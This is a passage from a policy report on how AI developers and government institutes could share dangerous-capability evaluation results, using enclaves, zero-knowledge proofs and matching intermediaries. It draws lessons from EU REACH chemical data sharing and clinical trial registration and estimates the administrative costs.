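Under Thurnherr's framework, a government institute considers whether the information might be proprietary and whether a leak could advance capabilities or threaten national security. If neither applies, the institute shares the information with the international network. If either does, it withholds the information for now, though it may still share it with a trusted ally. It decides unclear cases individually. Evaluation standards and testing software can clearly be shared, results for released models are unclear cases, and results for unreleased models stay private.

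The scheme does little to reduce repeated testing because rival developers normally count as part of the public and get the least detailed version. A separate tier could admit a few safety staff from each company if they agreed not to share the material with colleagues who build products. That agreement would be hard to enforce when the safety staff also work on improving models.

Each new recipient also raises the chance of a leak. If, for illustration, ten organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For this reason, an institute might give ten countries a summary but only one of them the transcripts.

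### An intermediary that says only whether a test exists

Sometimes a developer only needs to know that a comparable test exists, so that it can offer to pay for access. Take company B, which wants a baseline from virologists and doesn't know that company A already has one. A trusted intermediary, such as the AI Office or a government institute, could help in four steps:

1. Each developer files a short description of its tests under fixed headings: the threat, the type of test, the participants' skills, whether they had help from an AI, and the date.
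2. B files the same description for the study it is planning.
3. The intermediary looks for a match and answers only "yes" or "no".
4. If there is a match, it asks A whether B may get in touch. If A refuses, B learns nothing more.

If company A agrees, it can negotiate a price with company B, much as companies do for shared chemical data. Company B could save months of recruiting. If there is no match, both companies can find that out without revealing their plans.

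Even a "yes" reveals some information. Because there are only a few frontier developers, B may guess who ran the test. B could also submit invented plans to find out what its rivals are working on. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. The intermediary should therefore limit the number of queries and accept only plans that B has registered and must later account for.

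The headings also have to be precise enough that B doesn't wait for a baseline that turns out to use different tools or less skilled people, but not so narrow that no two studies match.

In principle, a sealed computer program could replace the human intermediary. Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each enters a figure into a program that both have inspected. The program outputs who has more, deletes the figures and shuts down. Two developers could compare descriptions of tests in the same way, which they can't do with the fingerprints of sealed plans. The program would need standard answers under every heading, because it couldn't ask a developer to clarify a vague phrase.

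### Running a private test on a private model

A secure enclave makes the sealed program possible. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its working memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which is called attestation. Outsiders can use the signature to check that nobody has swapped the software. A private test then works as follows:

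1. The developer and evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint against the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code, all encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
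5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small 2024 trial that OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The model and data stood in for material that would be secret in a real evaluation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but, by design, not the dataset.

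Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent most of the time preparing and approving the test, and agreeing on one with real secrets would surely take them longer.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid the usual choice between exposing the questions and handing over the model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. In one trial, AVERI used unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored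 the answers. In another trial, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The technical report gives neither the number of prompts nor the cost. It puts the extra computing at under 5%, a figure taken from Nvidia's earlier work. The clearest sign of the cost is Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of $10,943,400 to OpenMined, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. The grant supports OpenMined's work on enclaves for frontier evaluations in general, so it is a poor guide to the price of one more test.

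An enclave keeps data confidential only if the cloud provider and chip maker don't work together against the user. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. AVERI also couldn't have all of Google's code for running the model inspected, because some of it was proprietary and the team considered it too much work to replace. An evaluator that wanted to protect its questions from Google therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, which AVERI knew and accepted. Using another company's cloud and fully inspectable code would make the next trial more convincing.

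Larger models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between the chips might reveal details of the model. Both sides must also approve the code before it runs, which suits a fixed list of questions better than a cyber range where testers keep changing the harness. A developer could approve a general-purpose harness once, but testers might then miss capabilities that a better harness would bring out.

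Enclaves could still spare company B the expense of collecting its own human baseline. Suppose company A has a baseline from 40 virologists on 200 secret tasks. B could run its model on those tasks inside an enclave and compare the score with the virologists' results, without B seeing the tasks or A seeing the model. Neither company should receive the model's full answers, because they could reveal the questions to B, and A could use them to train a cheaper copy of the model. An automated grader inside the enclave or an independent expert would have to mark them.

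B would save the cost of its own baseline, but it would have to trust that A's tasks are relevant and correct. An independent expert who has read all 200 tasks could confirm that they are. Without such a check, B might base a release decision on a faulty test it cannot inspect.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't depend on trusting a chip maker. Suppose A says its model answered 124 of 200 virology questions correctly, or 62%. It could prove this in three steps:

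1. A publishes one fingerprint of its model's weights and another of the test questions and answers.
2. It runs the test and calculates a proof that a model with the first fingerprint gets 124 questions right on a test with the second, under a stated scoring rule.
3. B checks the proof with public software, without receiving the weights or the questions.

If A changed the model or reported 110 correct answers, the proof would fail. But calculating the proof takes far more computing than running the test. A developer could instead attach an enclave's signature to the score, which needs much less computing but brings back the need to trust the hardware. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient on large computations, and easier to operate, before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

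A valid proof of a score can still be misleading. Developer A could run the test ten times with different prompts and prove only the lowest score, unless it had registered the number of runs in advance. The proof also doesn't show whether the questions are relevant to a real attack, or whether A tried hard to elicit the model's abilities. Customers would also need evidence that the model they are using has the published fingerprint, so they know the score applies to it.

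### Whether a redacted result is enough to skip a test

Whether B can use A's redacted result depends on what B wants to avoid doing:

| What B wants to skip | What it needs from A | Whether redaction usually leaves enough |
|---|---|---|
| A test to decide whether its stronger model needs safeguards | A credible finding that A's weaker model is dangerous | Yes |
| Recruiting people for a baseline | The tasks, tools and time limits, and the participants' skills | No, because the tasks are secret, though an enclave might help |
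| Retesting an open-weight model that A has tested | The exact version, harness, elicitation and number of runs | Sometimes, if A has no reason to hide the harness |
| Testing whether its own new model is safe | All of the above, and detailed knowledge of A's model | Almost never |

Redaction makes findings of safety harder to reuse than findings of danger, and they are already harder to reuse without it. A developer can't rely on another developer's reassuring result without knowing the elicitation methods used, and the other developer may want to hide those methods because they are trade secrets and because an attacker could use them.

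An auditor could read developer A's methods and confirm that they were strong enough for the threat. Developer B would then be relying on the auditor's judgment, which may be good enough for deciding where to focus its own testing. Relying on the auditor probably wouldn't satisfy the European code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models, which requires the developer itself to have sufficient visibility into the reference model.

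## Evidence from chemical testing and clinical trials

AI developers have little experience relying on each other's test results, but European chemical companies have had to do so since 2008. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires competitors to share the results of animal tests and to get permission before running certain new ones. In medicine, laws and journals have pushed researchers to register clinical trials in advance, and US law requires them to report many of the results.

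### One company under REACH

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company must register any chemical it makes in the EU or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. The registration dossier describes the chemical's hazards, and the company must provide more data as its tonnage rises. A company may test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort and may not repeat a vertebrate study that already exists for the same substance.

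A company that plans to import 150 tonnes a year of a solvent that two competitors have already registered first sends an inquiry to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA checks for existing registrations of the substance and puts the company in touch with the registrants. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 5,131 inquiries that year. Companies registered only 362 substances for the first time in 2025, so most of the inquiries probably concerned substances already registered.

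The newcomer then negotiates for a "letter of access", which lets it refer to its competitors' animal studies in its own registration. Both sides must make every effort to set the price in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way", a rule ECHA (2017) quotes in its decision on one dispute. If they can't agree, each company usually pays an equal share. For a study that cost €120,000, the first two companies would have paid €60,000 each. The newcomer would pay €40,000, and the other two would each get €20,000 back. Once a study summary has been on file for 12 years, later registrants can use it for free.

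If the talks fail, the newcomer can ask ECHA for permission to refer to the studies anyway. According to ECHA's *Submit a dispute claim*, the newcomer must already have made an inquiry and must provide the correspondence that shows it tried to reach an agreement. An established company therefore can't keep a competitor off the market by refusing to sell access to its animal data.

At 150 tonnes, the newcomer needs a study of harm to unborn animals. The two competitors may have registered smaller quantities and never needed one. Before the newcomer can order the study from a laboratory, it has to put a testing proposal in its dossier, and ECHA examines every dossier that contains one, according to ECHA's *Dossier Evaluation* (2023). ECHA publishes proposals for vertebrate tests, and outsiders have 45 days to send in scientific information that might make the test unnecessary.

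According to the Irish regulator, HSA, ECHA can accept the test, accept it with changes, require additional tests, or reject the proposal. ECHA has 180 days to draft a decision, and the company and the EU's member states can comment before the decision becomes final. The newcomer may run the study only after that. If a fourth company arrives later, it must pay its share of that study too.

### Data reuse and refused tests

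Most companies share their test data. ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) names data sharing and joint registration as the main principles that reduce animal testing. The 2017 edition reports that companies had registered 98% of substances jointly, with the test data for each substance in one shared dossier. Much of the data is old, and as of July 2022, 53% of the experimental studies in ECHA's database dated from before REACH.

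These figures show widespread reuse, but we can't use them to calculate how many tests were avoided. REACH itself created the requirement for these studies, so three companies sharing one study doesn't necessarily mean that two tests were avoided. Without REACH, some of the three might never have tested the substance. To count the avoided tests, we would have to compare REACH with a law that required the same data but let each company collect its own.

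ECHA rarely refuses a test outright. *ECHA's annual evaluation report published* (2015) reports 129 decisions on testing proposals in 2014. ECHA accepted the proposed tests in 112 cases (87%), modified at least one test in 16 (12%) and rejected one proposal. It also concluded 239 examinations that year, but a final decision may come in a later year than the examination, so the difference between the two totals isn't the number of proposals that companies withdrew.

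One rejection in 129 could mean that ECHA approves almost anything, or that companies don't bother to propose a test when they know someone will look for existing data. Refusal statistics don't include tests that were never proposed, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence either way. The 16 modifications are easier to interpret, because in those cases ECHA changed the design of a test before any animals had died for a badly planned study.

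Between August 2009 and July 2012, ECHA published 817 proposals for vertebrate tests on 480 substances. A coalition of animal-protection groups commented on nearly half of them, according to *Experiences of the REACH testing proposals system to reduce animal testing*. ECHA has to take scientifically valid comments into account. An AI institute could similarly publish the outline of a planned human baseline and give other developers a few days to say if they already have one.

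The workload has since shrunk. ECHA examined 161 testing proposals in 2024 and sent 92 decisions, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. In 2025, ECHA sent 70 draft decisions.

### Arguing from a similar chemical

Sharing a study of the same substance is simple, but companies also try to avoid tests by using data on a similar substance, which is called read-across. A company might argue, for example, that its solvent differs from a well-studied one by a single carbon atom and that the body breaks both down in the same way. Read-across is much closer to what AI developers have to do when they use evidence about one model to draw conclusions about another.

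Read-across is common. CIRS's *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives*, a consultancy's summary of a June 2026 report, puts read-across at 24.4% of the options companies used to meet the data requirements, and experimental studies at 31.9%. Companies rely on read-across more for complex and expensive questions, such as cancer and effects on reproduction, than for simple ones such as skin irritation.

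According to CIRS, companies' justifications for skipping tests are uneven in quality and often fall below the legal standard, in which case ECHA asks for the missing tests. In its 2023 report, ECHA noted that animal data on long-term effects had increased over three years, mainly because its compliance checks had found justifications that did not meet the rules. In 2024 it carried out 313 such checks and sent companies 208 decisions asking for more data. ECHA had picked dossiers that seemed likely to have gaps, so the failure rate across all dossiers is probably lower.

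Chemists have far better grounds for arguing from one molecule to another than AI developers have for arguing from one model to another. They know the structure of both molecules, they have decades of data on related ones, and molecules, unlike models, aren't updated. If a chemicals regulator still rejects many of their comparisons, an AI regulator should expect to reject many developers' claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. An AI regulator that never checked those claims would spare developers more testing than the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) spares chemical companies, but some of the skipped tests would have been necessary.

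### Disputes over price

When companies have to share data, their disputes are mostly about price. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* covers the first 27 decisions ECHA published, 25 of them under REACH. The common complaints were that the seller wouldn't explain how it had set the price, that small and large producers paid the same, and that the price of a letter of access rose every year without a good reason.

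Twenty-five disputes is few for a system that covers thousands of substances, and ECHA handled all of its 2025 disputes within the legal deadline. But the count of formal disputes leaves out companies that pay too much because they can't afford a lawyer, or that give up on a product with small sales. According to an article about appeal cases on ECHA's website, the sharing rules have caused "considerable difficulties".

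Claimants also have obligations in ECHA disputes. In December 2018, ECHA ruled for one company because the other side had delayed stating its price without justification. Four days earlier, it had ruled against a claimant that had made too little effort to contact the other side. In some cases on ECHA's 2022 list, the claimant won but the case closed without a formal permission, which can happen when the claimant doesn't prove that it has paid its share.

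The procedure is slow compared with AI development. In one case, the parties were exchanging emails about access by June 2017. The company applied for permission on 12 December 2017, and ECHA decided on 25 May 2018, more than 23 weeks later. The company then appealed to ECHA's appeal board. The median leading AI model holds first place for about seven weeks, so a developer in the same position would have released its model, and probably the next one, before it learned whether it could use a competitor's data.

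Agreeing on a price formula in advance would avoid some of this. For a human baseline, each developer could pay an equal share of the documented cost of recruiting and paying participants. The developer that paid first would still lose its head start and might ask to be compensated for that too. REACH is no guide to what such a head start is worth.

Public bodies have trouble sharing data too. A 2025 EU regulation sets up a common platform for chemical data, partly because EU authorities weren't sharing enough with each other. That year, 18 years after REACH came into force, ECHA tested whether the new regulation would remove the obstacles to exchanging confidential data with other agencies, and concluded that this needed further work.

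### Heart trials before and after registration

Trial registries are supposed to stop researchers from picking their main result after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs of this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all of them, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year.

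Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0005). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

That clean split is also the study's main weakness. Anything else that changed around 2000 lines up with registration just as well, and Kaplan and Irvin say plainly that they can't show causation. They examined several other explanations:

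- Later trials might have compared the treatment with another effective drug, which is a harder test than a placebo. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less left to add. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the decline.
- The institute became more involved in designing and running the trials. Nearly 80% of the later trials had its direct involvement, while most of the earlier ones were the researchers' own initiatives.
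- Effective new drugs may have become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin find this unlikely, because nearly all the trials studied treatments that earlier research had already examined.

Their tables suggest that differences in what the trials measured don't account for most of the decline in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on indirect measures, such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of this kind. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. These groups are small, and classifying the outcomes involves some judgment.

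The best evidence that registration had an effect comes from the later group. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without a registered outcome, researchers could have presented many of these trials as successes, and the success rate might have been close to the earlier one. This shows that researchers had the opportunity to choose a favorable outcome after seeing the results, but not that those in the 1980s did so.

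The 8% success rate in the heart institute's later trials seems unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, and 33 of them (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The comparison is imperfect because some of those trials aimed only to show that a treatment was no worse than another. Still, there is little reason to expect registration to cut positive findings from 57% to 8% elsewhere.

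Registration would probably shift the results of AI evaluations in the opposite direction. Medical researchers usually hope to find that a treatment works, and registration makes that finding rarer, but developers close to a release usually hope to find no dangerous capability. If registration also makes the hoped-for result rarer in AI evaluations, as it may have in heart trials, reports of dangerous capabilities should become more common once it is compulsory. Researchers could test this prediction if some developers had to register before others.

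Pre-registration may have a smaller effect in AI than in clinical trials, because developers can run many tests before registering them, whereas nobody secretly runs a heart trial with thousands of patients before registering it.

### When sponsors don't report

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that its results will be made public. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered, and the regulation that settled this didn't take effect until 2017.

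DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the clarified rules by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 (40.9%) on time and another 964 late, for a total of 63.8%. They had posted nothing for the other 1,523. The share that complied stopped improving in July 2018, about six months after the first deadlines.

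The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion, but they found no fines or other enforcement action. The agency told them that it preferred voluntary compliance. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in 2021. The study's figures are now seven years old and don't cover what sponsors did after the notice.

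After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors. They were nearly 12 times as high for organisations with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%.

Frontier AI developers resemble the sponsors with high compliance. They are large companies with legal departments, and each will file reports often. A regulator would also have only a handful of developers to watch, whereas the FDA has thousands of sponsors. Developers' compliance is therefore likely to be higher than 41%, but the US government's own poor record suggests that public institutes may not reliably publish their results without an enforced deadline.

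The registry was valuable despite the gaps. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research in which results on ClinicalTrials.gov were often more complete than those in journal articles, and for many trials the registry was the only place where results appeared. Sponsors had to fill in a fixed table there, whereas researchers can choose what to emphasise in an article. The state AI laws mostly require summaries in the developer's own words, so developers can also choose what to emphasise.

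DeVito and colleagues could do their study because a public registry listed which trials existed, when each was due to report and who was responsible. They also set up a website that names every overdue trial. Outsiders can't track AI evaluations this way if developers register them privately or not at all.

### Learning from a competitor's failure

Disclosure could also reduce duplication in drug development, if companies abandon projects after a similar drug fails elsewhere. To see why they might, suppose two companies are developing different drugs that act on the same protein. Both believe there is a 30% chance that acting on this protein helps patients. If it does, each drug has a 60% chance of succeeding in its trial, and if it doesn't, both will fail. The second company's chance of success is therefore 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%.

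Then the first drug fails. The chance that the protein is a useful target falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%,

and the second company's chance of success falls to about 9%. It might reasonably stop and spend the money elsewhere, provided that it hears about the failure. The numbers are invented, but they also show the price of stopping. About one time in eleven, the company would be giving up a drug that would have succeeded.

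Measuring how much compulsory disclosure adds to this is difficult. A researcher would need to compare projects closely related to a disclosed failure with otherwise similar projects, before and after disclosure became compulsory. Even then, a fall in the number of closely related projects wouldn't by itself show that disclosure had caused it, because both companies might have lost confidence after reading the same laboratory study. Companies listed on a stock exchange often announce major failures to investors, so competitors may learn little new from compulsory disclosure. A rival's exit also leaves more of the market to the second company, which gives it a reason to continue.

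The US reporting law is also weakest for the trials from which competitors would learn the most, because sponsors can get a certificate that delays reporting when the FDA hasn't yet approved the product or its new use. DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials because they had certificates of delay, about 14% of those that would otherwise have been due. For the trials that were due, the estimated median time from collecting the last main data to submitting results was 424 days, accounting for trials that were still unreported.

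Drug companies have also shared failures voluntarily. In eTOX, a European project that began in 2010, they contributed confidential toxicology reports from their archives to a common database, with the non-profit Lhasa Limited as the intermediary. The project aimed to improve computer predictions of which compounds are toxic. A company could contribute old animal data without revealing its current projects to competitors. Better predictions can help a company drop a toxic compound before testing it on animals, but they don't replace the safety studies that regulators require for a new drug.

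Old AI evaluations might be worth pooling in the same way. Developers could give an intermediary their results for models they no longer sell, including results from tests that turned out to be faulty or too easy. Other developers could then avoid building the same bad tests, though they would learn less from the old results about whether their own newest models are safe.

### How far the comparison goes

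REACH reduces repeated tests mainly because many companies sell the same substance. Acetone from one factory is as toxic as acetone from another, apart from impurities, so one good study can cover both. AI developers' models differ, so the closest equivalent to a shared chemical study is a human baseline. Almost all of the REACH procedure would make sense for a baseline, including the inquiry, the shared cost, and a way to appeal if the data's owner refuses to share.

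The drug example does not apply to AI either, for a related reason. A company can learn from a competitor's failed trial because both drugs act on the same protein in the human body. Two AI models share nothing comparable, so a reassuring result for one is of little use to a competitor with a stronger model.

International guidelines also specify how to run most toxicology tests, and ECHA can have a laboratory's work audited. In 2025 it requested 12 audits, 11 of them on randomly chosen studies. A company that buys access to a study therefore has some assurance about how the laboratory did it. AI testers have no comparable standard for elicitation, so a buyer would have to examine the method used in each evaluation.

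A toxicology study also stays valid however many people read it, whereas each sale of an AI task set raises the risk of contamination, which could make the set less useful to everyone who has already paid for it. REACH has no rule for this problem because chemical companies don't have it.

The other large difference is time. Some chemical tests that ECHA requested in 2025 have deadlines as late as February 2030, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*. Waiting 180 days for a draft decision is acceptable for a substance that people will use for decades. An AI model may be obsolete by then, and its developers may have changed it several times while the regulator considered the plan.

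ECHA can refuse a redundant animal study because the study does harm. An AI rule modelled on REACH testing proposals would therefore best suit uplift studies with hazardous materials and cyber tests on the live internet, since running them can also do harm.

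## Administrative burden compared with the testing saved

Chemical companies that share a study save the cost of repeating it, but they also pay people to file inquiries, negotiate access and write dossiers. A rule on registration or sharing would impose similar administrative costs on AI developers, even in years when it saved no tests.

### When pooling pays for itself

Suppose n developers would each spend F on building the same kind of test, so that they spend nF in total. If they can pool a share s of the work, they pay for that share once instead of n times, and the total falls by s(n − 1)F. Each developer also spends c a year on filing plans, answering officials' questions and negotiating with the others. The net saving is

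s(n − 1)F − nc.

As an illustration, suppose five developers each need a test that costs $1 million to build, and each would spend $100,000 on administration to pool the work. If they can pool all of it, they avoid $4 million of work and spend $0.5 million on administration, a net saving of $3.5 million. If they can pool only a tenth, they avoid $0.4 million of work but still spend $0.5 million on administration, a net loss of $0.1 million.

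They break even when s equals nc / ((n − 1)F), which is 12.5% here. With two developers it would be 20%, and with a very large number it would approach c/F, or 10%. The number of developers therefore matters less than the ratio of paperwork cost to test cost.

The original figures also take for granted that all five developers would have built the test, that they would have built one a year, and that it would have been out of date a year later. The results change a lot if any of this is wrong:

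| Case | Yearly saving if developers pool everything | Yearly saving if they pool a tenth | Share they must pool to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $3.5 million | −$0.1 million | 12.5% |
| The test stays useful for two years | $1.5 million | −$0.3 million | 25% |
| Only two of the five would have built it | $0.5 million | −$0.4 million | 50% |
| The test costs $200,000 to build | $0.3 million | −$0.42 million | 62.5% |
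| Four such tests a year, with no extra paperwork | $15.5 million | $1.1 million | 3.1% |

Sharing a durable test is less worthwhile because developers would have rebuilt it less often. The last row is optimistic because paperwork usually grows with the number of tests, although a developer has to set up its filing system only once.

Estimates of the testing saved can easily be too high because they count duplicate tests that developers would never have run. The figures on shared studies under REACH have the same weakness. If a sharing law also requires every developer to have a human baseline, officials could report large savings on baselines, even though three of the five developers would not have collected one without the law.

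The share of a test that developers can reuse depends on the kind of test. A human baseline might cost $1 million, nearly all of it for recruiting and paying experts, and other developers can reuse most of the result. If 90% is reusable (s = 0.9), five developers would save $3.1 million. An uplift study with the same budget might spend $200,000 on the protocol, tasks and scoring rubric, and the rest on participants who have to use one particular model. Only the $200,000 is reusable, so the saving falls to $0.3 million. A rule that covered only uplift studies would therefore add paperwork for little saving.

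### What evaluations cost

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) divides the burden of an evaluation into intrusiveness and resources. An evaluation is intrusive if it interferes with the developer's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. The resources include development costs, for designing the test and fitting it into the developer's systems, and execution costs, for the computing, time and staff needed for each run.

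Developers can pool only part of the development costs. Each still has to connect the test to its own systems and pay for its own runs. F in the formula should therefore exclude the cost of running the test, or s will look larger than it is.

Mougan and colleagues compare three sets of tests in which a model must find and exploit flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the code segments in which its makers have planted a flaw. It is cheap to set up and run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is only a weak sign of risk.
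- BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. Testers have to set up and coordinate several systems, and the runs need more computing.
- CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

The comparison ranks the costs in words, without prices, but it does show where they come from. BountyBench's extra cost comes partly from integration, and much of CyberGym's comes from running more tasks. Even with sharing, each developer would have to pay for both itself. As cyber tests become more realistic, sharing can remove a smaller fraction of their cost. All three sets also come from published research, so developers didn't need a sharing law to learn about them.

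CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million gives a very rough idea of what a government evaluation costs. If the centre had spent two full years' budget only on the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026, they would have averaged less than $500,000 each. The true average is probably lower, because the centre has other work and testers can reuse tasks across models. This suggests that $1 million is too high for building an ordinary benchmark, though it may be too low for a large laboratory trial with human participants.

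Mougan and colleagues want researchers who develop evaluations to document the burden of those evaluations and compare it with that of the alternatives. If developers reported three numbers for each test (the cost of building it, the cost of one run, and the staff hours spent on integration), a regulator could estimate s instead of guessing it.

### What the paperwork costs

At an assumed $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. A company with $500 million in revenue, the level above which the American state laws impose their heaviest duties, would spend 0.02% of its revenue on the filings. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend 5%.

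Under Mougan and colleagues' approach, a regulator should judge the burden relative to the developer's size and consider how much the developer created its own constraints. A large company that leaves one week for testing because it has already announced a launch date has less reason to complain about paperwork than a small company that can't afford another employee.

A frontier developer's scarcer resource is probably people who know how to test models. According to AI Security Institute notes from a meeting of the government institutes' network, evaluators have limited money, staff and time. A plan that takes 160 hours of testers' time would occupy two of them full time for two weeks, and the developer may have to drop a test to write it. A company could hire compliance staff to do the writing, but they would still need the testers to explain what they had done.

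Careful testing already involves a good deal of administration. The AI Security Institute expects its lightest tier of tests to take a few days, and the whole process, including quality checks and a report, to take one to two weeks. These are targets for an ideal process, not measured averages, but they suggest that checking and writing up a quick automated test can take as long as running it. A legal duty to report adds less work than it seems to if the tester would have written a report anyway.

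In the study of clinical trials by DeVito and colleagues, frequent filers had a better record than other sponsors. This fits with learning how to file being a lot of work, which such sponsors can spread over many reports, though the evidence is indirect. Large sponsors may also worry more about their reputation.

Overlapping laws raise c without saving any tests. California, New York and Illinois will each require a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. From 2027, a large developer could send 12 summaries a year about the same models. If each took 40 hours from scratch, the total would be 480 hours. If the developer instead did the analysis once a quarter and spent ten hours adapting it for each additional state, the total would be 240 hours. Both totals are illustrative, but the second is probably closer because the three laws share much of their wording.

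Industry groups describe the problem in stronger terms. The European AI Forum (2025), which represents AI start-ups and smaller companies, told the European Commission that overlapping transparency duties and duplicate documentation and assessments significantly increase costs and slow innovation. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, so this is not an independent estimate. Most of them are also far too small to train a frontier model, and their complaint covers EU digital law as a whole. It is decent evidence that companies face overlapping demands, but it can't supply a value for c.

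Regulators also have an interest in the answer. Several of Mougan's co-authors on the burden analysis work for the EU's AI Office, which would receive the reports, and one declares a financial stake in Irregular, which sells evaluations. Someone independent could estimate the burden by timing staff at several developers as they prepare the same filing. Developers could make this easier by recording the hours they spend on filings during the first year of New York's law, before anyone asks them to defend a figure.

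### Does pre-registration slow testers down?

Supporters of pre-registration provide the most useful statements about its burden, because they have no reason to exaggerate it. Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval may take more resources than other approaches, since testers have to document their work throughout the evaluation and not only at the end. It is also poorly suited to very short timelines and routine tests.

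They expect pre-registration to make up for part of its administrative burden later. A team that plans its analysis before collecting data may notice that it has too few participants, or no task for an important ability, while it can still fix the problem. If it instead pays 40 virologists and then discovers that the study needed 80, it loses much more than the time it takes to write a plan. Planning also leaves the team with material it can reuse.

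This benefit is probably smaller for frontier developers. Carro and colleagues consider the protocol most valuable for small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure, and doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory has to do for a frontier model. A company that already plans its tests well would gain little from repeating that planning on a form, but would still have to complete the documentation. Most of the benefit would go to outsiders, who could check the company's report.

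The AI Security Institute reportedly holds that registration speeds up its work. That is broadly right, but the institute's own description is narrower. It writes, reviews and approves its experiments before it receives a model, so that it can run them immediately. It also drafts the results report, including the headline statements it expects to make. The plan covers the background, methods and elicitation guidelines, but leaves the final prompts and settings open until testers have used the model.

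This moves work to an earlier date. The institute doesn't claim that it reduces the total, and gives no figure for the time saved. But an hour before the model arrives can be less valuable than an hour afterwards. If a team has access for five working days and would otherwise spend the first one settling its methods, settling them in advance gives it five days of testing instead of four, a 25% increase. That could be worthwhile even if the advance work took two days.

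The institute approves these plans internally, so its experience doesn't show how long an outside registry or regulator would take. A developer could get the same head start by writing a plan without filing it. Filing the finished plan would add little work.

Experts seem to agree on many evaluation practices, but it is less clear whether they agree on this one. A 2026 Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own, reportedly reached consensus on 27 of 32 candidate practices. The study is probably Evals-consensus, which, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), follows a pre-registered protocol and invites people from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

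The review behind *Evaluation Cards* also fed into a Delphi study, and the paper's list of items includes preregistering plans for an evaluation's development and design. The similar wording suggests that this is the same study that covered 32 practices, and that pre-registration was one of them. Knowing that 27 practices reached consensus doesn't show whether pre-registration was among them, or whether developers, auditors and regulators rated it differently. A split between those groups would matter more than the overall result, because developers would do most of the paperwork while auditors and regulators would get most of the information.

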